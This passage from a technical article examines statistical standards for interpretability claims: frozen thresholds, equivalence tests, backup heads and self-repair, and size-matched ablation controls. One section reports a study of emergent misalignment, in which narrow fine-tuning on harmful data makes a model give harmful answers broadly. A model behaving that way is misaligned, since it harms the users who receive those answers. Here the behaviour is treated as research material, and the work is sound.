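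The minimum also applied only to the AUROC, and the researchers compared the ablation's effect only with zero. A claim that this direction is necessary for the model to capitulate would have required a second minimum for the ablation, such as a drop of 5 percentage points, which the estimated drop of 4.8 points would have narrowly missed.

### Frozen thresholds can still be bad tests

A threshold is informative only if results can fall short of it. Bugaud's 2026 conference paper, *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate that gives claims chances to fail. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on models they have not used before. They then intervene on the proposed mechanism with controls and several doses, and report effect sizes. Finally, they check whether the claim holds under new conditions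 without retuning anything.

Bugaud applied this to Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network, and to internal dimensions that do not vary with the input. On 300 fresh models, blind prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. At the pre-registered cut-off, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the true cases. Changing the network's weights produced the expected break in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. But 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their pre-registered thresholds. Without these results, readers would not know how many ideas Bugaud had tried. The failures don't show that the thresholds were well chosen, since a high enough threshold would reject every hypothesis.

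A team can also keep its threshold but change something else in a way that makes failure impossible. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried to give a complete account of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. The account had to meet four numerical thresholds, which McCann describes as pre-registered. McCann then checked the account against four more models, which had the same input and output weights but were otherwise trained separately.

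| What the bar measures | Bar | Original model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between the account's outputs and the model's | below 0.0001 | 0.00017, missed | three pass, one misses |
| Largest mean squared difference in weights | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30, all fail |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
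| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation losses | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | same measurement as the row above |

The original model's three passes are uninformative, as McCann says openly. The final account was built from the model's own weights, so the difference in weights had to be zero. For the correlations, McCann first predicted each component's effect from gradients at a single point, but the correlations across five models ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below the 0.99 threshold. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, whose predictions equal the mean-ablation effect by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors. The switch guaranteed that the correlations would pass the unchanged threshold.

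The only substantive test of the original model missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74, which McCann calls a "near-miss". Under a plan that defines only passes and failures, this result is a failure. McCann also describes a change to the training method as the project's only deviation from the original proposal, but the paper reports that the predictor, the way the account was written and the number of test samples also changed. A complete list of deviations would make such changes easier to find.

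Verdict rules can also leave out a possible result, as Richards's did. Richards predicted that planes through two active sparse autoencoder features would have more holonomy than planes through one active and one inactive feature. Holonomy measures how far a pair of reference directions has turned after a trip around a small loop, which is a sign of curved geometry. Richards set 25%, or 0.223 on a log scale, as the smallest difference that would count as material. The prediction would be corroborated if the whole 95% interval lay above 0.223 and falsified if it lay entirely below, but the rules gave no verdict for an interval that contained 0.223.

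Over 390 text passages in Gemma 2 2B, the difference was −0.294 on the log scale, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. The active planes had about 26% less holonomy, so the rule correctly rejected the prediction. Richards also calls the reversal material, but the plan had no verdict for a material effect in the opposite direction. The matching limit would be −0.223, a reduction of 20%, which lies inside the interval. The data are therefore good evidence for a reduction, but not for a reduction of at least 20%. In later checks, distortion in the measurement procedure accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference between planes, a possible explanation that freezing the analysis could not rule out.

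A frozen rule can be badly designed. Aamir and Bin Adil also scanned individual attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best head had an AUROC of 0.840, above the threshold of 0.821 that corrected for all 784 heads. It failed because the plan also required it to beat a threshold calculated for that head alone, which was 0.924. Qwen2.5-3B passed even though its best head reached only 0.706. The researchers kept the original verdicts as their main result and separately reported the verdicts without the faulty requirement. This was the right approach because readers can see both the mistake and its effect.

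### Failed or unscoreable?

Some experiments go wrong in ways that leave a prediction untested, and it would be misleading to count that prediction as failed. But a team that could set aside any result it disliked would never have to report a failed prediction. Li and Sreedhar addressed both problems by setting validity checks in advance.

Their models learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", then began to prefer "he" later in training. The researchers edited the training text to weaken or strengthen the evidence for this rule, and ran a similar experiment on the choice between "a" and "an". They made 42 predictions in all, and treated a prediction as unscoreable if the measure worked properly in too few runs or if the edited text damaged unrelated abilities.

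| Verdict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 22 | Reversing all the evidence for "she" after girls' names destroyed the rule in all three runs. |
| Failed | 12 | They predicted that the "an" rule would survive when the evidence for and against it was about equal, but it fell below the survival mark in all three runs. |
| Unscoreable | 8 | Reversing 64.5% of the evidence for "she" destroyed the rule in all three runs, but damaged unrelated abilities in two. |

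The last example would have counted as a success without the check, which is good evidence that the researchers did not use "unscoreable" to hide failures. They also counted a prediction that fell short by 0.008 as a failure. The success rate is 65% among the 34 scored predictions and 52% among all 42. A paper should give both figures, since a high rate among scored predictions means little if most predictions were unscoreable. The paper's summary table lists 13 predictions for the main experiments on weakening and restoring the pronoun rule, but an appendix counts 12.

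Bellibatlu and colleagues use a similar check. They report but do not interpret the result for any model whose answers to identical requests match less than 90% of the time. Such a model is already inconsistent, so its agreement has less room to fall when the wording changes.

In the 144-head example, the plan could set the verdict on every head to "unscoreable" if the logit difference cannot fall by more than 0.3 logits. This check must not use the results for the selected heads, because the team could then fail it on purpose after a disappointing result.

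### One path among thousands

Fixing the analysis plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the answer they want, but it doesn't show that other reasonable analyses would agree. Mahale measured how often such analyses disagree in one much-studied case, GPT-2 small's prediction of the correct name.

Mahale varied seven choices in the search for a circuit: the search objective, the ablation method, the type of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt variant and the random seed. Every option came from published software or research. There were 18,480 planned combinations, or specifications, but one search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. In the main version, the statement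 classifies the behaviour as depending mostly on early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(c)[n(c) − 1] / [N(N − 1)],

where n(c) is the number of specifications that give statement c, and N is the total number that give any statement. With this many specifications, it is almost exactly 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", had a share of 41.1%, and the second, "late layers, sparse", had 28.5%. Over all nine statements that occurred, the squared shares add up to 0.268, so the flip rate is 73.2%.

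The flip rate covers only 7,561 of the 15,840 specifications. The other 8,279 (52.3%) were discarded because no circuit met the size-selection rule, so there was no statement to compare. If "no circuit" counted as an answer, two random specifications would disagree about 67% of the time, and in three-quarters of those disagreements one analyst would have a circuit and the other would have none. The rule rejected 0.3% of specifications with one metric and 77.9% with another, so the first metric supplied 52% of the remaining results instead of the planned 25%.

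The headline figure overstates the disagreement about where the behaviour is located, because much of it comes from differences in circuit size. Standardising the metric, the most influential single choice, still leaves a flip rate of 59.4%. The rate falls to 27.1% when the statement mentions only the layers and the comparison covers only circuits of equal size. The rate for random circuits of matching sizes is 38.2%, so the circuits found by the search disagree less often than random ones, but they still often disagree about whether the early, middle or late layers matter most.

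A researcher could have honestly pre-registered any of these specifications. The most common statement came from 41.1% of the specifications that produced one, so most of those plans would have led to a different statement. Mahale's study covers only one small model and one task, its options are not all equally good, and it tests searches for whole circuits rather than ablations of a head chosen in advance. A single-head result could be more stable, though the group of neurons in Yavuz's study passed or failed a 10% minimum depending on the ablation method.

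Researchers can test robustness by specifying several analyses in advance instead of one. For the 144-head example, the plan could name two ablation methods and two sets of sentence templates, and call a head necessary only if it passes in all four combinations. Like the two tests in the earlier plan, these requirements need no extra correction, but they make a real effect easier to miss. If passing in any one combination were enough, the correction would have to cover all four. With a larger set of analyses, the team could set in advance the share that must agree, then report the share that did. Mahale's most lenient standard was 80%, about twice what the most common statement achieved.

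## What follows when an effect is not significant or falls below the minimum?

Under the plans described so far, a head is "not shown to be necessary" if its effect is not significant or falls below the minimum. This can mean the effect is too small to matter, or that the experiment was too imprecise to measure it. The confidence interval distinguishes these cases. The table gives 95% intervals for five invented heads, with the minimum set at 0.3 logits.

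| 95% interval for the drop (logits) | Reading | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | real but negligible | "Removing the head lowers the average margin, but by far less than our minimum." |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | real, size unresolved | "Removing the head lowers the margin. The drop may or may not reach 0.3 logits." |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | exceeds the minimum | "Removing the head lowers the margin by more than 0.3 logits." |
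| −0.05 to 0.55 | uninformative | "The experiment could not tell a material drop from no drop." |
| −0.02 to 0.04 | negligible, not distinguished from zero | "Any average drop is far below 0.3 logits, and there may be none." |

The second and third heads pass the two-part rule because their estimates, the midpoints of their intervals, are 0.35 and 0.5. The other three fail it. If a paper reports only that these three failed, readers can't tell that two of them have negligible effects while the fourth might have a drop of half a logit. With the usual standard deviation of 0.5 logits, about a dozen prompts give an interval as wide as the fourth head's, and about 1,000 give one as narrow as the fifth's.

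These intervals are appropriate for a single head that the team chose in advance. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads would make them about 1.8 times as wide, but it would not change the conclusion for any of the five heads here.

### Testing whether an effect is small

A non-significant result is not evidence of no effect, as the fourth head shows. Patra and Jha also distinguish a negligible effect from an effect of exactly zero. An equivalence test can support only the claim that the effect is negligible. It reverses the usual null hypothesis, because the team assumes the effect is at least as large as the minimum and looks for evidence against that assumption.

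The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction:

- z for the upper limit = (0.3 − D)/SE
- z for the lower limit = (D + 0.3)/SE

The effect counts as negligible at the 0.05 level if both z-statistics exceed 1.645. The p-value to report is the larger of the two p-values, with no correction for running two tests.

Each test allows a 5% error rate on one side, so the procedure amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. This can confuse readers who expect a 95% interval. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied whether replacing a language model that grades research proposals with a newer version changes the grades. Giving both versions the same background facts narrowed the gap between them by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. They report that an equivalence test excludes effects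 of 0.143 or more. That bound is the upper end of the 90% interval, so it lies inside the 95% interval. Requiring the whole 95% interval to lie inside the equivalence range means running each test at the stricter 0.025 level.

For the head with a drop of 0.2 logits and a standard error of 0.05, the 90% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28. The drop is significantly above zero and significantly below the minimum, and these two results are consistent. To reject a necessity claim, the team needs only the upper test, which tests whether the drop is below the minimum, because a head whose removal improves the model's performance isn't necessary either.

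If the team runs the equivalence test on 144 heads and lists the ones that pass, it has to correct for multiple testing across all 144, and the head with the drop of 0.2 would no longer pass. If it instead claims that every head's effect is below the minimum, it needs no correction, because that claim already requires all 144 heads to pass.

### What the experiment could have detected

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would find significant with a given power, usually 80%. For a one-sided test against zero it is

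(z₁ + 0.84) × s/√n,

where z₁ is the corrected cut-off. With 144 heads and 100 prompts, this comes to 4.23 × 0.05, or 0.21 logits, so the experiment would usually detect a drop of 0.3. With ten prompts it is 0.67 logits, and a non-significant result would say very little about a drop of 0.3.

This figure is most useful before the experiment. Afterwards, the interval is a better guide, because a design that can detect the minimum 80% of the time can still produce an ambiguous result. For a single head and 17 prompts, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.3 logits. An estimate of 0.15 would not be significant, but its 90% interval would run from −0.05 to 0.35, which includes drops above the minimum.

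Showing that an effect is negligible can take more prompts than detecting a large one. If a head's true drop is zero, about 24 prompts give an 80% chance of passing both equivalence tests. If its true drop is 0.2 logits, the same chance requires about 155 prompts, because the drop is only 0.1 logits below the minimum.

### 195 rows from 75 prompts

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad data, such as reckless medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that encodes only a misaligned character. If one exists, removing it from the model's weights should reduce the model's preference for misaligned answers more than its ability to write a villain.

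Nadaf measured the preference for misaligned answers and the ability to write bad characters as differences in log-probability between two fixed answers, in nats (the natural-log units also used for logits). The preference fell by 0.233 nats and the ability by 0.460. The first drop minus the second was −0.227, with a 95% interval from −0.838 to 0.347. This is the wrong direction for a defence, which should reduce the preference more than the ability.

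Before the run, Nadaf set ±0.4 standard deviations as the range of negligible differences. The interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, inside that range, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335. The experiment seemed to show that any difference was too small to matter.

But the 195 rows in the misalignment test came from only 75 prompts, each paired with two or three alternative aligned answers, and the 120 rows in the other test came from 24 items, each in five framings. When Nadaf recalculated with prompts as the unit, the interval extended beyond ±0.4 and the minimum detectable effect exceeded 0.4. Nadaf then withdrew the claim of equivalence and said only that the test had found no difference. Near-duplicate rows that inflate z in a test against zero can also make an equivalence test too easy to pass, so a plan should fix the unit of analysis as well as the range.

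The range was also wide. The two versions of the interval imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 nats, so ±0.4 standard deviations is about ±1 nat. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.233 nats, less than a quarter of that, so the difference would have been well inside the range even if the ability to write villains had not fallen at all. Passing the test could have ruled out a large protective effect, but not a small one that was perfectly selective.

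The control ablations show that the measure could detect an effect. Removing a direction tied to depicting bad characters lowered the model's ability to depict them by 0.799 nats and its preference for misaligned answers by only 0.048 nats.

Another of Nadaf's results belongs in the first row of the outcome table. Training on bad data from four subjects together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding four separately trained updates did (interval 9.3 to 16.0). The minimum, fixed in advance as 40% of one subject's effect, was about 47 nats. This interaction is therefore real but well below the minimum. Nadaf writes in an appendix that the interval is too wide to fit inside ±47 nats, which is hard to reconcile with the published interval, since that lies well inside this range.

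### Taking the margin from the data

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models notice changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered activations inside a model, asked it whether anything had changed, and compared its answers with those from sham runs in which nothing was altered. In the largest experiment, two models gave 11,216 pairs of usable answers. The AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

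The result is a clear case of a significant but negligible effect. Another measure of discrimination, d′, is zero at chance. Its estimate was 0.0039 with an interval from 0.0017 to 0.0062, so a test against zero would have supported a claim of introspection.

Ferrara did not fix a negligible range in advance. The paper instead reports the tightest margin at which the equivalence test would pass:

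tightest margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + 1.645 × SE.

The smallest margin that passed at the 0.05 level was about 0.11 percentage points. A margin of 0.15 points passed (p < 0.0001), but a margin of 0.10 points did not (p = 0.081).

The tightest margin that the data support is a legitimate upper confidence limit, and it gives readers more information than a verdict alone. But an equivalence test that uses this margin cannot fail, because any data set supports some margin. If a small study had an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of 5 percentage points, its tightest margin would be 8.2 points, and its authors could still write that they had "bounded" the effect. The margin also shrinks as the sample grows, for the same reason that the smallest significant effect does. Researchers then judge whether the margin is negligible after they have seen it.

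Ferrara argues that an AUROC of 50.1% would put one extra case in a thousand in the right order, which no monitoring system could use. That is convincing for a margin this small, but if the margin were 2 or 3 points, readers could reasonably ask what the researchers would have called negligible beforehand. A team can avoid this problem by stating its margin in the plan and also reporting the tightest one.

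The limit also covers only sampling error. The main analysis dropped pairs with answers that could not be parsed. Counting those answers as not reporting a change would have moved d′ from 0.0039 to −0.1217. Ferrara reports this and declines to interpret the sign of the effect.

Two further checks make the null result more believable. A model fine-tuned to report such changes was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of the two main models detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the activations contained information about the changes. However, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, almost always answered that nothing had changed, so its answers could hardly distinguish altered runs from shams. Its stated confidence separated them with an AUROC of 0.647. The tight limit therefore applies to the yes-or-no answers, not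 to all the information in the model's output.

### Two heads that cover for each other

Even a well-run equivalence test on a single head does not show that the model doesn't use that head. For example, heads A and B could form an OR gate, where either one can supply the whole signal for the right name.

| Heads ablated | Margin (logits) | Drop (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | – |
| A | 3 | 0 |
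| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

Removing either head alone has exactly zero effect, but removing both eliminates the entire margin. Testing more prompts only narrows the interval around zero for each head. It is true that removing A alone lowers the margin by less than 0.3 logits, but the model may still use A, since A could be the head that supplies the signal in every intact run.

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 are an early example of what researchers now call "self-repair". In 2023, McGrath and colleagues gave the name "Hydra effect" to a similar pattern, in which other components change what they do after an ablation and part of the behaviour survives. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the later findings. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. When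 an earlier head stops promoting that token, this head suppresses it less. Rushing and Nanda found late-layer neurons that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated. They also attributed part of the recovery to normalisation, which rescales the remaining signals. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### Finding a backup before it is needed

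Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on every measurement of the two heads in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, before and after removing the heads it might be backing up:

growth = effect of ablating B with A already removed − effect of ablating B in the intact model.

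For the heads in the table, B's growth is 3 − 0 = 3 logits. An irrelevant head would score 0 − 0 = 0. The published score uses the squared change in the model's whole output distribution instead of the margin, so it can be computed without a list of correct answers.

They tested the method on the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing all three lowered the margin by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

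Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model alone. Removing other trios of heads did similar damage, but the figure for growth then fell to 40%, slightly below chance.

A high rank does not prove that a head carries out the repair, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then held candidate heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. If those heads were compensating, holding them should lower the margin further. Holding the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57 logits, and holding the eight heads with the highest growth lowered it by 0.90. Holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. This is good evidence that the selected heads do much of the compensating in this task.

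The evidence from other groups of heads is weaker. Growth and measured repair agreed in direction in 11 of 12 further cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), where 1 is perfect. Growth is a reasonable way to pick candidates, but the team still has to test them.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components already counteract the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation removes what they were counteracting. They doubt that ablation switches these components on. Suppose head A adds 4 logits and a later head subtracts 1 in response, leaving a margin of 3. Ablating A removes both contributions, so the measured drop is 3 logits even though A added 4.

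An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without the component, so it can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. Their dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the component carries no information about the answer, and −1 when it carries the signal for the opposite answer. They predict a straight line for each later component:

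contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes at λ = 0. They call a component that opposes the signal a counterweight, and its γ is negative.

They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero after correction, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

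These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in most of the components tested. They do not establish the paper's larger claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Three of the ten heads did not follow the rule, and the researchers chose the 81 neurons and directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood. The researchers also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit the results at the same doses.

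The two accounts can describe the same head. If a head contributes nothing while A is intact and 1 logit when A's signal is gone, Gong and colleagues would call it a dormant backup. In the formula above, the same head has an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −1. Under either account, a small drop from one ablation is the net effect after the rest of the model has responded, so it does not measure how much the head was contributing.

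Whether an effect reaches the minimum also depends on the dose. Zero, mean and resample ablation usually correspond to different values of λ, which is one reason a head's effect can reach 0.3 logits under one method but not another.

### Naming sets in the plan

If heads can compensate for each other, the plan should name the combinations that the team will test. Testing every combination is rarely practical. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and testing every triple on 100 prompts would take almost 49 million runs of the model. The statistical correction is manageable, because the Bonferroni cut-off for z rises only to about 4.4 for all pairs and 5.2 for all triples.

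The earlier plan for the 144-head example could instead include these steps:

1. **Nominate partners.** On the selection prompts, ablate each of the five selected heads, then ablate each of the other 143 heads as well. Record how much each one's effect grows.
2. **Freeze the sets.** Before writing the held-out prompts, name up to three sets. Earlier research can also supply them, as it does for the name movers and their backups.
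3. **Test each set.** Apply the 0.3-logit minimum to the drop beyond matched controls, using random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers. Larger sets tend to do more damage whatever they contain.
4. **Correct for every claim.** Five heads and three sets make eight tests. If the standard deviation stays at 0.5 logits, this raises the estimate needed for the first pass by less than 0.01 logits.
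5. **Check the members.** Ablate the rest of the set first, then measure what each member adds. A useless third head added to A and B would leave the joint drop at 3 logits, so the set would pass with an idle member.
6. **Check unrelated text.** If the ablated model also gets much worse at predicting ordinary text, the set may matter to language in general and not to this behaviour in particular.

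If heads A and B pass together and an equivalence test shows that each has a negligible effect alone, the paper can say that the pair is necessary under this ablation but neither head is necessary by itself. If no named set passes, the heads may still belong to a larger, untested group.

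## Does a large and significant effect show that the component is necessary?

Suppose removing one of the 144 heads lowers the margin by 0.5 logits on held-out prompts, and the minimum-effect test is significant after correction. The drop is then very probably real and large enough. But a coding error could have kept the team from isolating that head. An equally large disturbance elsewhere in the layer might lower the margin as much, or the head might matter just as much to tasks that don't involve names. The two-part rule can't exclude these possibilities, because it checks only the size and significance of the measured drop.

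### Did the code ablate the right thing?

To ablate a single head in GPT-2 small, the code has to change that head's output before the layer mixes it with the other heads' outputs. Each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a list of 768, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. The first 64 numbers belong to the first head only until the multiplication. Afterwards, every number can contain a contribution from all 12 heads, so setting the first 64 to zero removes a small part of every head's output and leaves most of the first head's output in place.

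Finding this mistake in existing code prompted Huang to write *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* In GPT-2 small, the faulty code's head effects were almost unrelated to the correct ones (a correlation of 0.057), and Huang found the same in a smaller relative, DistilGPT2. The two versions differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head in GPT-2 small. That is only about a sixth of the effect of the most important heads, although Huang calls the two comparable. The scrambled ranking is the more serious problem, because a team could find large, significant effects and attribute them to the wrong heads.

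A related mistake is to measure one quantity and change another. Jiang's *Refit the Probe* compares transformers with Mamba models, which process text through a running state instead of attention. A Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, so code that saves only the stream is one block behind. The saved values differ from the correct ones by about 31% of their size in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

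Simple tests catch most of these errors. Huang's code checks that the ablation sets only the requested head's numbers to zero and that switching the ablation off restores the original output. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) includes four interventions that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself, so any change in the output means the code has a bug.

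### Does the head matter only to this task?

Huang then used the corrected code to look for heads that help GPT-2 small copy a sequence. Each prompt had four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang ablated all 144 heads one at a time on 100 prompts, picked the five whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the correct word, and measured their effects again on another 100 prompts.

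On the new prompts, removing one of the five heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which typically cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 control sets of either kind had as large an average drop as the selected heads, so both p-values were 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 controls.

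Huang also ablated the heads on addition problems and subtracted the drop on addition from the drop on copying, to test whether the heads matter to copying in particular.

| Run | Extra drop on copying, selected heads (nats) | p against random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 prompts per task | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 prompts per task | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 prompts per task | 0.492 | 0.001 |

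In the first run, the selected heads' average drop on addition was 0.412 − 0.139, or 0.273 nats, about two-thirds of their drop on copying. Huang had committed to reporting the larger run regardless of the result, which was weaker. The selected heads in GPT-2 small therefore have a large, replicated effect on copying, but the evidence that this effect is specific to copying is poor. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage could easily affect other tasks.

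Addition was a weak control task, though. GPT-2 small got none of the problems right and gave the correct sum a typical probability of about 0.06%. Ablation can lower that probability further, but it can't damage an ability the model doesn't have. A better control is a task the model does well, with a similar clean margin.

A head needed for every task is still needed for picking the right name, so a plain necessity claim doesn't require specificity. But readers usually take "this head is necessary for picking the right name" to mean that the head does something specific to that task. The Mechanistic Validity page *Criterion I3 — Specificity* describes the alternative as a hub, a component that many computations pass through. It calls for a comparison with a control task or control variable, and for reporting both scores and their ratio.

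Like a share of a total, the ratio can be high when both effects are tiny, so a minimum on the difference is safer. Suppose ablating a head lowers the score by 0.5 logits on names and by 0.1 on subject-verb agreement. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, and the two come from separate prompts. The difference of 0.4 then has a standard error of 0.07, so it is clearly above zero. But a test against a minimum of 0.3 gives a z of 1.4, which is too low to show that the difference exceeds the minimum.

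Another way to rule out general damage is to predict how an intervention should change the answer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M strings with 50 copies of one symbol and 150 of another, or the reverse, and measured how far the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words. They ablated selected heads to see how much of this shift disappeared. They also replaced the heads' outputs with their average outputs on strings with the opposite counts. This should move the answer by a known amount in a known direction, which random damage is unlikely to do.

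In one arrangement of the symbols, ablating a single head removed 90.6% of the shift, and the replacement test came within about 3% of the predicted change. But the shift was only 0.239 logits, so the ablation removed about 0.22 logits. In another arrangement, ablating 12 heads removed 65.5% of a 1.965-logit shift, or about 1.29 logits, which is almost six times as much.

Li and colleagues then asked the model which of two states, such as an item being open or closed, had more reports supporting it. Ablating eight heads selected using only symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the heads matter beyond the prompts used to find them. The researchers still use "necessity" only to describe the result of the ablation test.

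### Would any disturbance of that size do the same damage?

Ablating a component removes its computation but also shifts the residual stream, and some parts of a network may be fragile to any shift of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated the two effects in an image classifier that combines Mamba blocks with attention blocks. They tested every one of these blocks in three sizes of the model on 50,000 images.

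Mean ablation adds the difference between a block's average output and its current output. For their control, Kousar and Zia left the output in place and added the same difference with its entries shuffled. If the difference is (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), the shuffled version might be (0.2, 0.3, −0.1). Both have a length of 0.37 and enter the network at the same point, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They repeated this with ten shuffles per block and calculated

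content effect = damage from the real ablation − average damage from the shuffled versions.

The table gives four of the 12 blocks in the smallest model, with damage in percentage points of accuracy.

| Block | Real ablation | Shuffled control | Content effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 (attention) | 1.13 | 1.30 | −0.16 (−0.31 to 0.00) |
| L2B5 (attention) | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 (−0.16 to +0.09) |
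| L2B0 (Mamba) | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 (−0.02 to +0.19) |
| L3B3 (attention) | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 (+0.10 to +0.29) |

Block L2B4 shows what the two-part rule can miss. Removing it does more damage than removing any other block. The p-value against zero is below 10⁻³⁸, and the block would pass even a minimum-effect test with a minimum of half a percentage point. Yet the shuffled disturbances do at least as much damage as removing the block. In this model, only L3B3 has a content effect significantly above zero after Holm correction. That effect is equivalent to 95 of the 50,000 images, well below half a percentage point, so no block would pass if the team applied the same minimum to the content effect.

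The average content effect over the 12 blocks was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The whole interval lies inside the ±0.10 range that Kousar and Zia set after a pilot and before the main runs. Positive and negative effects in different blocks can cancel to give an average near zero, so the results for individual blocks are more informative.

The shuffled control can detect real differences. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, the real ablation of a block cost as much as 4.2 points more accuracy than the shuffled version. The largest such excess in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier, was 1.0 point. But ablating blocks in those models also does much more damage overall. Relative to total damage, the difference between real and shuffled ablations was about as large in the smallest MambaVision model as in Swin-T.

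Shuffling can be too harsh, because it can put large values into entries that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled control caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of about half the entries without moving any, and the average result for MambaVision hardly changed. A single shuffle is also unreliable. The first block of Swin-T had a content effect of +1.65 points with one shuffle but +0.32 with ten.

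A block's content may still matter when the control does as much damage as the ablation. The control adds noise to the block's output, whereas the ablation removes the output, so the two could do equal damage for different reasons. Removing all six attention blocks together caused a loss of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled disturbances that were kept aligned across blocks, so these blocks matter as a group. Testing one block at a time can miss this, as it can with backup heads.

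The comparison can be adapted to other kinds of component. For sparse autoencoder features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds other random features to the control set until removing them would change the residual stream about as much as removing the features being tested. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering directions, which researchers add to the activations, with three controls: one of the same size, one derived from the same examples with shuffled labels, and one that disrupts the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The learned directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the intended behaviour, while the effects of all three controls were near zero. Even so, the paper does not claim that the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

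### Would another ablation give the same answer?

Huang used only zero ablation, which sets a head's output to a value the model may never have seen in training. Some of the 0.412-nat drop could come from that unfamiliar value. The neurons Yavuz tested had a sizeable effect under zero ablation but almost none under resample ablation, so the measured effect can depend heavily on the ablation method.

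Resample ablation keeps to familiar values but disturbs the network more than mean ablation does. If x is the component's output on this input and x′ its output on another, independent input, then

variance of (x′ − x) = 2 × variance of x,

so the typical disturbance is √2, or about 1.4, times as large as replacing x with its average. In MambaVision, seven of the 12 blocks lost significantly more accuracy under resample ablation than under mean ablation, and none lost significantly less. If damage grows in proportion to the disturbance, a head with a drop of 0.22 logits under mean ablation would have a drop of about 0.31 under resample ablation and reach the 0.3-logit minimum. Each ablation method therefore needs its own matched controls.

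Even with mean ablation, researchers must choose which inputs to average over. On larger images, Kousar and Zia found an average content effect of +0.23 points when they recalculated the averages on those images, but almost exactly zero when they reused averages from smaller images. How the ablation compares with a control can also depend on the metric. For L3B3, the real ablation hurt accuracy more than the control did, but hurt log-probability less.

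### Is the information still there?

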